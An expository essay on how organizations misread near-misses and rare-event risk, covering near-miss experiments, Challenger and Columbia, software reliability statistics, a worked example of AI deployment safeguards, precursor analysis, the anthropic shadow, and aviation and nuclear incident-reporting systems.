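That choice was not necessarily foolish. Sandman argued that people who don't know the odds can reasonably treat a harmless near-miss as evidence about them. But the students had failure data, and Dillon and Tinsley checked whether they had revised the odds. In their analysis, people felt less danger even when they did not lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that this feeling comes from quick association with an event that turned out well, while people make the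 estimate by following rules.

### Resilience and vulnerability

If the feeling depends on what the near-miss brings to mind, describing the same event differently should change the feeling. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested this with stories about a hurricane, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. They distinguished a resilient near-miss, which people see as a disaster that did not occur, from a vulnerable near-miss, which people see as a disaster that almost happened. A manager might have seen the six vapour clouds at Texas City either way, recalling that the unit shut down and nobody was hurt, or that an explosion needed only an ignition source.

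People who saw a near-miss as a sign of resilience made riskier choices, and seeing it as a sign of vulnerability counteracted this. According to Sandman's summary of the research in AIHA, people who hear about a vulnerable near-miss take precautions about as often as people who hear about no near-miss. If he is right, a safety manager who tells staff how close they came to disaster can remove their false comfort but shouldn't expect to make them much more cautious than they would have been without the near-miss.

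A later experiment by Dillon and Tinsley, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), fits that reading. Dillon and Tinsley told participants that a hurricane threatened them and varied what they knew of earlier storms. Those who heard of a near-miss without damage were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard nothing about earlier storms or those who heard of a near-miss with visible harm. Hearing of the harmless near-miss made people more optimistic in general, and this optimism accounted for part of the change in their choices, but their willingness to take risks stayed the same.

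Dillon's *Close encounters*, an article for people who work on disaster preparedness, gives a slightly different explanation. The near-misses people remember change how bad they expect a disaster's consequences to be, but not how likely they think it is. The experiments do not settle whether general optimism or a milder picture of the danger explains more of the effect. Either way, publishing better probabilities may not help much, because people who have experienced different near-misses respond differently to the same probability.

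The experiments also define near-misses more narrowly than most safety managers do. Tinsley and colleagues studied only good outcomes that depended on chance, and excluded last-minute rescues. "Resilience" therefore overstates what their participants saw, since no safeguard had worked. Their findings apply more directly to Texas City than to the false alarm of November 1979, when officers exposed the error by checking independent sensors.

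Evidence from real storms is mixed. In 1996, people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran followed. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, whose study Dillon describes, looked for a "cry wolf" effect and found that the needless evacuation played only a minor role in how people responded to Fran. But when Hurricane Dorian failed to make landfall in Florida in 2019, residents of flood-prone areas told researchers that they worried less about flooding than before. Worry changes more easily than behaviour, and the South Carolina evacuees also had a different experience from people who stay home and are unharmed. The laboratory effect is real, but it may not be as large when a person's own house is at stake.

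### The O-rings before Challenger

Organizations may be able to guard against such errors by having people check one another's judgement. NASA held reviews before every space shuttle launch, but they did not correct the error.

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint between segments. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings.

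The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed the history of those joints in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found a repeating sequence. Engineers saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged the increased risk, tested and analysed the problem, and formally accepted the risk. NASA then launched, and when the shuttle came back safely, the flight became part of the evidence for the next review.

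In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eaten 0.053 inches into one of the first-line rings. NASA kept flying. When erosion appeared again in early 1984, engineers calculated that it could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a test ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed. They were now accepting a measured amount of damage instead of none. In January 1985, after a launch with the joints at 53°F (12°C), they found that soot had blown past a first-line ring. The second ring had held, so reviewers accepted this too. On a flight that April, the first ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, failed to seal, and gas damaged the second. NASA's booster managers imposed a formal constraint on further launches but waived it flight after flight while engineers looked for a better design.

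Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing bad has yet followed them. Each decision was defensible by the standard at the time, because the previous decision had loosened that standard. Anyone comparing the joints of late 1985 with the original design would have seen a serious failure, but the reviewers mostly compared them with those on the last flight they had approved.

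This history weakened the engineers' case on the night before the accident. The forecast was unusually cold, and Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature they had experience with. NASA's managers asked for data to support the limit and pointed out that rings had also been damaged on warm days. Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves and then reversed the advice. The senior officials who gave the launch final approval never heard about the argument.

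The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, rejected the reasoning behind the margins. He argued that because nobody had designed the rings to erode, erosion was a clue that something was wrong and could not show how much safety remained. He compared relying on the success of earlier flights to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

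The commission also found that the managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings. Those flights ranged from cold to warm, so temperature seemed not to matter much. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found heat-damaged rings on four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above and on every colder launch. *Challenger* launched at 36°F (2°C). NASA already had these figures, but nobody had thought to compare the uneventful flights with the near-misses.

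Many people first thought that managers knew the danger of launching Challenger and gambled to keep to the schedule. Vaughan expected to find something similar, but concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026) takes up her view, describing the disaster as the predictable result of institutions managing risk under competitive pressure without giving their safety staff enough independence. Perrow thought Vaughan had blamed culture when she should have blamed power. The record of the evening before the launch gives him some support, since a senior Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Vaughan's account explains why years of O-ring erosion did not lead anyone to stop the flights, while Perrow's explains how managers overrode the engineers once they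 did object.

### Foam before Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* and hit its left wing. The wing failed during the return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven crew died.

NASA originally required that nothing come off the tank and hit the shuttle, but debris damaged the shuttle on the first flight in 1981, and workers replaced about 300 of its heat-resistant tiles. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) counts at least seven launches before *Columbia*'s last on which foam struck the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted any loss of foam and found it on more than 80 percent of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Over two decades, NASA came to treat a breach of its requirements as a repair job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece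 from the same part of the tank dented one of the boosters, and managers decided not to classify it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again.

The foam strikes closely resembled the O-ring damage, and NASA had Vaughan's book by then, but in one respect the foam was harder to recognize as a danger. Damage to the rings got worse during 1985, and engineers who worked on them were alarmed enough to object in writing and then by telephone. The foam strikes showed no such trend, and most had done only minor damage. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit, but their managers did not pursue the request, partly because they already believed that foam could not seriously hurt the shuttle. Twenty years of safe landings had shaped that belief, and without pictures nobody could challenge it in time.

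The board blamed NASA's priorities as well as its beliefs. Its report concluded that NASA "had conflicting goals of cost, schedule, and safety" and that safety "lost out."

### Superstitious learning

Besides accepting warning signs, an organization can err when nothing has visibly gone wrong, by crediting a good outcome to whatever it happened to be doing. Barbara Levitt and James March called this superstitious learning in a 1988 review of research on organizations. It occurs when people feel strongly that they have learned something but are mistaken about which actions caused which results. If an organization succeeds whatever it does, they argued, success will reinforce the routines it happened to adopt early, and it will become committed to them without having tested them against alternatives.

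NASA may have drawn this kind of lesson from the moon landings. Risk analysis had given Apollo poor odds, and when the landings succeeded, people took this as a sign that the analysis was too pessimistic. By one account, Apollo succeeded despite those odds because its engineers worked obsessively to reduce risk. NASA then designed the shuttle without such analysis. The design put a fragile spacecraft beside the fuel tanks and gave the crew no way to escape during launch.

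In the 1990s, NASA adopted a policy of building missions "faster, better, cheaper", according to Harvard Business Review's *Management Lessons from Mars*. The Mars Pathfinder mission of 1997 was a celebrated success, and the Mars Polar Lander failed in 1999. Pathfinder's team could have made just as many mistakes, but NASA did not hold detailed reviews of missions that had worked, so it never found out whether they had, and the policy got the credit for Pathfinder by default. According to Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, researchers who studied airlines say that repeated success turns current practice into routine, and decision makers look less hard for ways to improve it.

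A lesson learned this way can hold until conditions change. In AIHA, Sandman says that all hospital nurses have broken infection-control rules without anyone falling ill, and many conclude that the rules leave room for error. In 2014 two nurses in Dallas caught Ebola from a patient, and Ebola leaves much less room for error than the infections nurses usually see. Sandman did not know whether the two had broken any rule, so the case illustrates the danger but doesn't prove that overconfidence caused the infections. The O-rings fit the same pattern, since almost all of NASA's reassuring experience came from launches in warmer weather.

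### Who recognizes a near-miss?

These accounts suggest that an organization must first notice that a success was a near-miss. Dillon, Tinsley, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University and Edward Rogers of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center studied when that happens, using a database of in-flight anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. According to BYU News, staff were more likely to record near-misses, instead of passing them off as successes, when leaders emphasized the project's importance and when they put safety ahead of other goals such as efficiency. NASA was recording few near-misses in the period when *Columbia* flew.

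This is encouraging, because it suggests that managers can change a habit of mind that the experiments might make look fixed. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, though, because nobody assigned leaders at random to talk about safety, and the number of recorded anomalies depends on how many occurred as well as how many were noticed. The loss of a spacecraft could lead managers to stress safety and engineers to write more reports, without the managers' emphasis causing the extra reports. The shuttle programme's history fits that possibility, since attention to anomalies revived after large failures and then declined again.

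Recording a near-miss also takes more than recognizing it. In a survey of 349 hospital nurses, *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* found that only 33 percent correctly recognized a near-miss. Another 42 percent called it a hazard, 17 percent an adverse event and 8 percent a sentinel event, the hospital term for the most serious kind, so those who misclassified it did not generally take it for a success. Just over half said they rarely or never reported near-misses, even though their stated intention to report was only slightly below their intention to look for causes or change their own practice. These nurses mostly seem to have dealt with the immediate problem and moved on, much like the pharmacists who phoned one doctor at a time.

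Fear can also keep people from reporting near-misses. In *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, Jung (2021) found that radiation oncology staff, who treat cancer with doses that can do serious harm, did not report every kind of near-miss equally. The study focused on psychological safety, the shared belief that speaking up will not be held against anyone. An empty reporting system may therefore mean that staff felt reassured, misread the event, had no time or were afraid, and each case needs a different remedy.

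### What hindsight does to the evidence

Experiments support the claim that individuals read lucky escapes as successes. Researchers changed only the ending of a story, or added one paragraph, so they can identify what caused the difference in participants' responses. But most of the dangers were imaginary, and participants had no colleagues to argue with. The evidence for normalization of deviance comes mainly from case histories, which show what happens inside real organizations over many years, as experiments can't. However, researchers usually choose these cases because a disaster followed. Superstitious learning rests on a theoretical argument with examples.

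Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen reported in Harvard Business Review that "multiple near misses preceded (and foreshadowed) every disaster and business crisis we studied" (quoted in Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, 2019). Turner had found the same about unheeded warnings in his 85 disasters. But a manager needs to know how often near-misses lead to disaster, which neither finding shows. Suppose that ten of 1,000 chemical plants explode and that all ten had near-misses beforehand. The risk to a plant with near-misses then depends on how many of the other plants also had them, which the case histories of the ten don't show. If 90 did, a plant with near-misses has a 10 percent chance of exploding, ten times the average. If 900 did, its chance is about 1.1 percent, barely above the average of 1 percent.

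Sandman makes the same objection using the example of a tank that blew up yesterday. Investigators will search its past for near-misses and almost always find some, but few will ask whether the tanks that didn't blow up had just as many. He adds that safety professionals have their own bias, a version of the gambler's fallacy in which they believe a run of near-misses means an accident is "due".

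By the time of *Columbia*'s last flight, NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle. The theory of normalization explains how NASA came to accept O-ring erosion and foam strikes, which killed two crews, but it explains the other waivers equally well, so it doesn't help a manager decide which ones to worry about. The same problem arises when the theory is applied elsewhere. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* argues that AI companies show production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy (Vaughan's term for the way an organization's divisions keep people from seeing the whole) and the erosion of independent oversight. These may well be present, but they are also common in companies that never have a disaster.

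Vaughan was aware of hindsight bias and tried to reconstruct what people believed at each review, before anyone knew the outcome. That makes her book good evidence about how engineers and managers came to accept the damage, though it can't show how often such acceptance ends badly. Some of the warnings were also on record before the accident. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote in July 1985 that a failure of the joint could cost lives, and he and his colleagues opposed the launch the night before. This counts against a purely psychological explanation of *Challenger*, because several of the people who worked most closely on the rings had recognized a near-miss as a warning, and the organization launched anyway. Tinsley writes that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes at fault and that more basic psychological factors also play a part.

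Researchers could avoid much of the trouble with hindsight by selecting near-misses as they occur and tracking what follows. The NASA anomaly study comes closest to this, because its database covered two decades of missions, not just those that ended in disaster. But its results show only whether people recorded near-misses, not whether missions whose staff recorded more of them later lost fewer spacecraft.

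## How much can safe experience prove about a rare catastrophe?

NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing one before *Challenger*. An engineer who knew nothing about O-rings could still have worked out how much comfort those flights justified. Suppose that every flight has the same unknown chance p of ending in disaster, and that one flight's outcome does not affect the next. The chance that n flights in a row all go well is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a surprising piece of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they keep is the solution of

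(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is called the rule of three.

For the 24 shuttle flights, the bound was about 12 percent, or one disaster in eight flights. It falls to 1 percent after 300 clean trials, and to 1 in 10,000 after about 30,000. If one failure occurs in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it, because a system that fails once in 1,000 trials would usually get through 300 without a failure, just as a perfect system would.

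The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the 77 years since then without a nuclear war put the upper limit on the annual risk at just under 4 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A constant risk of that size would make war more likely than not within two decades, so the record rules out only very high risks. This calculation also treats 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, like any other year without a nuclear war.

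### Software that must almost never fail

Software engineers ran into these limits when computers took over critical jobs in aircraft. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

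They then considered an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for t hours without a failure. Such an observer should give the program only an even chance of lasting another t hours. Even odds of lasting a billion hours therefore require a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years. An observer can start with a more favourable opinion, but then the conclusion depends mostly on that opinion. Anyone who believes, after only 1,000 hours of testing, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have believed more or less the same at the start.

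Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a rare failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If the system only just met that standard, the first failure would take, on average, more than 1.1 million years to appear with one copy and 114 years with 10,000. Such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

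Developers also repair faults as they find them, which usually makes a program more reliable, but the gains shrink. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures are found and fixed early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

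Butler and Finelli extrapolated the process of finding and repairing faults for a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over its first six repairs. To reach the airliner standard, its developers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. This calculation assumes that every repair works, but a repair can introduce a worse fault, and finding that out from operation requires running the repaired version for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems with a long history of fixes, the next fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

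A company might instead point to its earlier products. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1/12, or about 8 percent. The formula also requires the new product to resemble the old ones. AI developers assume this of successive models, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software.

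Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought their basic message still held. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then had to worry about whether the test equipment itself was right. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what can be shown, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extreme reliability.

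Operating experience is still useful. A fault that affects one use in 1,000 is easy to find and measure, and both pairs of researchers accepted testing for modest goals. For extreme goals, designers can avoid relying on the software alone. Under British nuclear guidelines, designers could not claim a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, which forced them to provide separate safety mechanisms as well.

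### A worked example with two unknowns

The rule of three counts both a near-miss and an uneventful day as "no disaster". To see what a near-miss adds, suppose a company releases a product in a series of deployments. Let a be the chance that a dangerous event starts during a deployment, and q the chance that the safeguard fails to stop it. A catastrophe requires both, so its chance is a × q. The company doesn't know a or q, but each is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5, independently of the other. Each averages (0.01 + 0.5)/2 = 0.255, so the starting risk is 0.255 × 0.255, or about 6.5 percent per deployment.

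Suppose the first deployment is quiet. This had probability 1 − a, which is 0.99 if a is low and 0.5 if a is high. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a is high falls from one half to 0.5/(0.99 + 0.5), or 0.336. The average value of a becomes 0.336 × 0.5 + 0.664 × 0.01 = 0.174. The safeguard was not tested, so q stays at 0.255, and the risk falls to 0.174 × 0.255, or 4.4 percent.

Now suppose the first deployment brings a near-miss instead, in which a dangerous event starts and the safeguard stops it. The probability of this is a × (1 − q). It is fifty times as likely if a is high as if a is low, so the probability that a is high rises to 0.98 and the average of a rises to 0.490. Seeing the safeguard work lowers the average of q to 0.174, by the same arithmetic as in the quiet case. The risk is now 0.490 × 0.174, or 8.6 percent, so the company should be more worried than before even though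 the safeguard worked.

A second near-miss in the second deployment lowers the risk to 5.5 percent, below where it started. The company already knew that dangerous events were common, so it learns almost nothing more about a. But it does learn about q, because a bad safeguard would stop two events in a row only a quarter of the time, while a good one would do so 98 percent of the time. The average of q drops to 0.110. After five near-misses in five deployments, the risk is 1.3 percent.

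| What the company has seen | Average a | Average q | Risk in the next deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.255 | 0.255 | 6.5% |
| One quiet deployment | 0.174 | 0.255 | 4.4% |
| One near-miss | 0.490 | 0.174 | 8.6% |
| Two near-misses in two deployments | 0.500 | 0.110 | 5.5% |
| Five near-misses in five deployments | 0.500 | 0.026 | 1.3% |
| Five near-misses, then a stronger model against which the safeguard is untested | 0.500 | 0.255 | 13% |

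So a manager who takes comfort from a run of near-misses may be reasoning correctly, but only while the safeguard and the threat stay the same. The last row shows what happens if the company replaces its product with a much stronger AI model, and the safeguard's record against the old model is no guide to how it will do against the new one. Then q goes back to 0.255. The company still knows that dangerous events start in about half of all deployments, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.255, or about 13 percent. That is twice the starting value and ten times the company's estimate just before the change.

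A long quiet record is fragile for a different reason, which is that the safeguard has never had to act. After 20 quiet deployments the risk is about 0.26 percent, but all of that improvement comes from a lower value of a, and q is still 0.255. If a new model makes dangerous events common, the company's risk returns to about 13 percent.

After nine quiet deployments the risk is 0.28 percent, and a near-miss in the tenth more than triples it to 1.0 percent. A near-miss in the first deployment raised the risk by only a third. If a company already knew that a was 0.5, a single near-miss would teach it only about the safeguard, and its risk would fall from 13 to 9 percent.

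If the safeguard failed and luck prevented the harm, as with the vapour clouds at Texas City, the evidence about q points the other way. Both averages become 0.490, and the chance that the next deployment produces a dangerous event that gets past the safeguard is 24 percent. A company that recorded the event as a success for its safeguard would estimate that chance at 8.6 percent.

The exact percentages depend on the invented starting values. Two of the assumptions also make the company look safer than it may be. The first is that a and q are unrelated. An organization that often lets dangerous events start may well maintain its safeguards badly too, and then a near-miss that shows a is high would also be bad news about q. The second is that five successes are five separate tests. If the same easy event happened five times, the company has mostly learned that its safeguard can handle that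 event.

### Estimating accidents from precursors

The example has one safeguard, but most serious accidents need several things to go wrong in turn. Precursor analysis uses the steps that did happen to estimate the frequency of the accident that didn't:

accident frequency = frequency of the precursor × probability that the remaining steps follow, given the precursor

Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh discussed what near misses imply for risk assessment in *The Analysis of Accident Precursors and Near Misses* (1990). The US nuclear regulator has run an accident precursor programme for decades, according to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*.

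Counting near-misses at the Texas City refinery allows a much more specific estimate of the explosion risk than counting explosions alone. The refinery's tower released six vapour clouds in the ten years before the explosion, or 0.6 a year. If each cloud had a one in ten chance of igniting, the expected frequency of explosions was 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 a year, about one every 17 years. An analyst who knew only that ten years had passed without an explosion could have said, by the rule of three, that the frequency was probably below 0.3 a year.

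The extra precision comes from the ignition figure, which is an assumption here. If the true chance were one in 100, the estimate would be one explosion every 167 years. An analyst could get a better figure by studying how often engines run near the tower, or by counting how many vapour clouds at other refineries caught fire. Clouds are much more common than explosions, so data can help improve this figure.

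When precursors differ in severity, analysts can add up their conditional probabilities and divide by the total operating time. Suppose a group of plants records four precursors in 100 plant-years. Two had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident, one had a 1 in 200 chance and one had a 1 in 100 chance. These add up to 0.017, and dividing by 100 gives 0.00017 accidents per plant-year, or about one in 5,900 years. A hundred accident-free plant-years alone could not have shown that the rate was below 0.03 accidents per plant-year. The precursor estimate, however, depends mostly on the four conditional probabilities.

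Those probabilities are hardest to trust when several safeguards remain. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 demands and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000. If a single fault disables both, as a nuclear explosion near Thule would have silenced the base and the bomber together, the probability that both fail could be as high as one in 100. So the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 100 even if the failure rate for each safeguard is correct.

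Experience is a poor check on whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli considered a system in which three separately written programs vote, so that a fault in one does no harm. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are unrelated, two should fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If two actually fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely still show no joint failure. Engineers who took that as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

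Separately written versions of a program tend to fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 such versions on a million inputs and found that joint failures were far more common than independence would predict. Different teams can make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

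Precursor analysis also covers only the accident paths that somebody has thought of. *Accident precursors, near misses, and warning signs* (Saleh, Saltmarsh and colleagues, 2013) lists finding overlooked accident sequences as one use of precursors. When an event fits no known path, analysts should therefore revisit their model before they calculate anything from the event.

### What survivors cannot observe

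Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record makes the worst catastrophes look rarer than they are, because people cannot find in their own past an event that would have prevented their existence.

Ćirković and colleagues use the example of a volcanic eruption large enough to threaten humanity. Suppose that in each long period of human evolution there is a 0.5 chance of such an eruption, and that humanity survives one with probability 0.1. Each period then has three possible outcomes: no eruption (0.5), an eruption with survivors (0.05), or an eruption without survivors (0.45). Survivors can look back only on the first two, and an eruption occurs in 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11, of those cases. They would therefore conclude that eruptions were 5.5 times rarer than they were. This error grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero,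 so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we cannot use history to be confident about the risk of events that would certainly wipe everyone out.

Ćirković and colleagues dispute a well-known argument about particle accelerators. Piet Hut and Martin Rees reasoned that accelerators are unlikely to set off a disaster that destroys the planet, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth for about 4.5 billion years with more energy than any accelerator could reach. Ćirković and colleagues reply that the Earth's survival gives no reassurance, because observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived.

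In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the whole idea of an anthropic shadow. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no danger of extinction. Both find evidence of past eruptions on Earth, none of which ended life there. Only Jill could have found that life on Earth had ended, but they now have the same evidence about eruptions. Jill can plainly treat the Earth's long survival as a sign that deadly eruptions are rare, and Thomas argues that Jack can too.

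On his account, the 5.5 figure comes from ignoring the evidence that survival provides. Suppose the record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which humanity survived, and compare a true eruption rate of 1 in 2 with a rate of 1 in 11. Given that humanity survived, the record is about four times as probable under the higher rate, the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But the probability of humanity surviving all eleven periods is only 0.14 percent under the higher rate, against 39 percent under the lower one, a ratio of about 280. Together, the two ratios favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, and the lower rate is the one obtained by simply counting eruptions.

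If Thomas is right, the rule of three applies even to events that nobody could survive. His example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy everything nearby. To avoid the bias, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom had used the late formation of the Earth to estimate that such events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. Thomas divides the 13.7 billion years without one by three and gets a minimum of about 4.5 billion years.

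The dispute is still open because the answer depends partly on what people should believe before they know who or where they are, and philosophers disagree about that. Turchin accepts the anthropic shadow in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years.

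The disagreement matters less for human-made dangers. Ćirković and colleagues say the bias mainly affects natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and note that people can generally learn little from deep history about hazards they create themselves. Survivors of a nuclear war would have records of it, so the bias could hide only a war that left no survivors. The ceiling of just under 4 percent a year is loose mainly because 77 years is a short time.

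Both sides accept that ordinary survivorship bias distorts evidence, as does studying only organizations that had disasters. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has died of a heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet. It would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100.

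## Which organizations have learned from rare events, and how?

Precursor analysis works only if somebody records the precursors and tells the people who could have the next accident. In the 1970s, the American aviation and nuclear power industries each had a disaster after an almost identical near-miss, and in both cases the warning had reached only a few people. Both industries then built institutions to spread such warnings.

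### A reporting system that pilots would use

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit Mount Weather in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same kind of misunderstanding. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots told their company, but there was no way to share the warning with other airlines.

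In May 1975 the FAA started a programme to collect reports of such events, but received none in six months. The FAA could fine pilots and suspend their licences, and the pilots' union argued that the same agency could not also receive their admissions. The union wanted NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to hold the reports instead. AOPA, an association of private pilots, credits James Dow, then the FAA's deputy administrator, with insisting on strong immunity for reporters despite a "significant bureaucratic battle". The Aviation Safety Reporting System, funded by the FAA and run by NASA, opened in April 1976 and soon received about 400 reports a month.

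Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone crews can all send in reports, which may describe an unsafe event or just a hazard that somebody noticed. Two protections encourage them to do so. Federal regulations, which NASA (2016) reproduces, bar the FAA from using a report in any enforcement action unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for example from a controller. In that case it can record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspension if the reporter meets four conditions:

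- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a reason to report it promptly, even if nobody else seems to have noticed.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, then read each report within five working days and combine reports of the same event. An analyst may telephone the reporter if something is unclear. Staff then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing and destroy the original report. They add anonymous versions of the more informative reports to a public database. NASA states that the system has never revealed a reporter's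 identity.

The reporting system cannot order changes, so when a report describes a continuing hazard, analysts alert whoever can remove it. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that crews could miss in bad weather. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern and promised to correct them. Analysts can also search the database for wider problems, and since 2007 they have studied wake turbulence encounters for the FAA.

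The reports cannot show how often a hazard occurs, because people choose whether to send them. The system received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. That 39 percent drop does not mean flying became safer. It is also hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because there is no record of the accidents its alerts averted.

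### The valve at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. The emergency pumps started automatically. But as the pressure fell, some of the remaining water boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how full the system was. The gauge rose, so they thought there was too much water and turned the emergency pumps off. After about 20 minutes they realized the valve was open, and they blocked the leak. The reactor had been running at 9 percent of full power and suffered no damage.

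Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, proposed in November 1977 that the company tell its customers when not to turn off the pumps. Bert Dunn, another engineer there, warned in February 1978 that the same sequence at full power could have uncovered and damaged the reactor's fuel. A colleague raised a technical question about the proposed instruction, nobody settled the question, and the company sent no such instruction to the plants that used its reactors. James Creswell, an inspector at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had also become worried about Davis-Besse, and he met with two of the commissioners on 22 March 1979.

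Six days later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, which was running at 97 percent power. The operators saw the gauge rise and cut back the emergency water. A light on their panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had signaled it to close. More than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

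*On the Edge* (Marcus and Nichols, 1999) lists events at plants in Ohio and Switzerland as an "exact replica" of Three Mile Island. That is slightly too strong for Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant, where low power gave the operators much more time, but the causal path was the same until they noticed the valve. The warning at Davis-Besse was unusually clear, and engineers understood it correctly within months. But there was no way to turn a worry raised by two engineers at one company into an instruction that operators at every similar plant had to learn.

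### Putting a number on near-misses

In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis advised the NRC to make more use of operating experience when estimating the risk of accidents. The NRC began its accident precursor programme the following year and still runs it.

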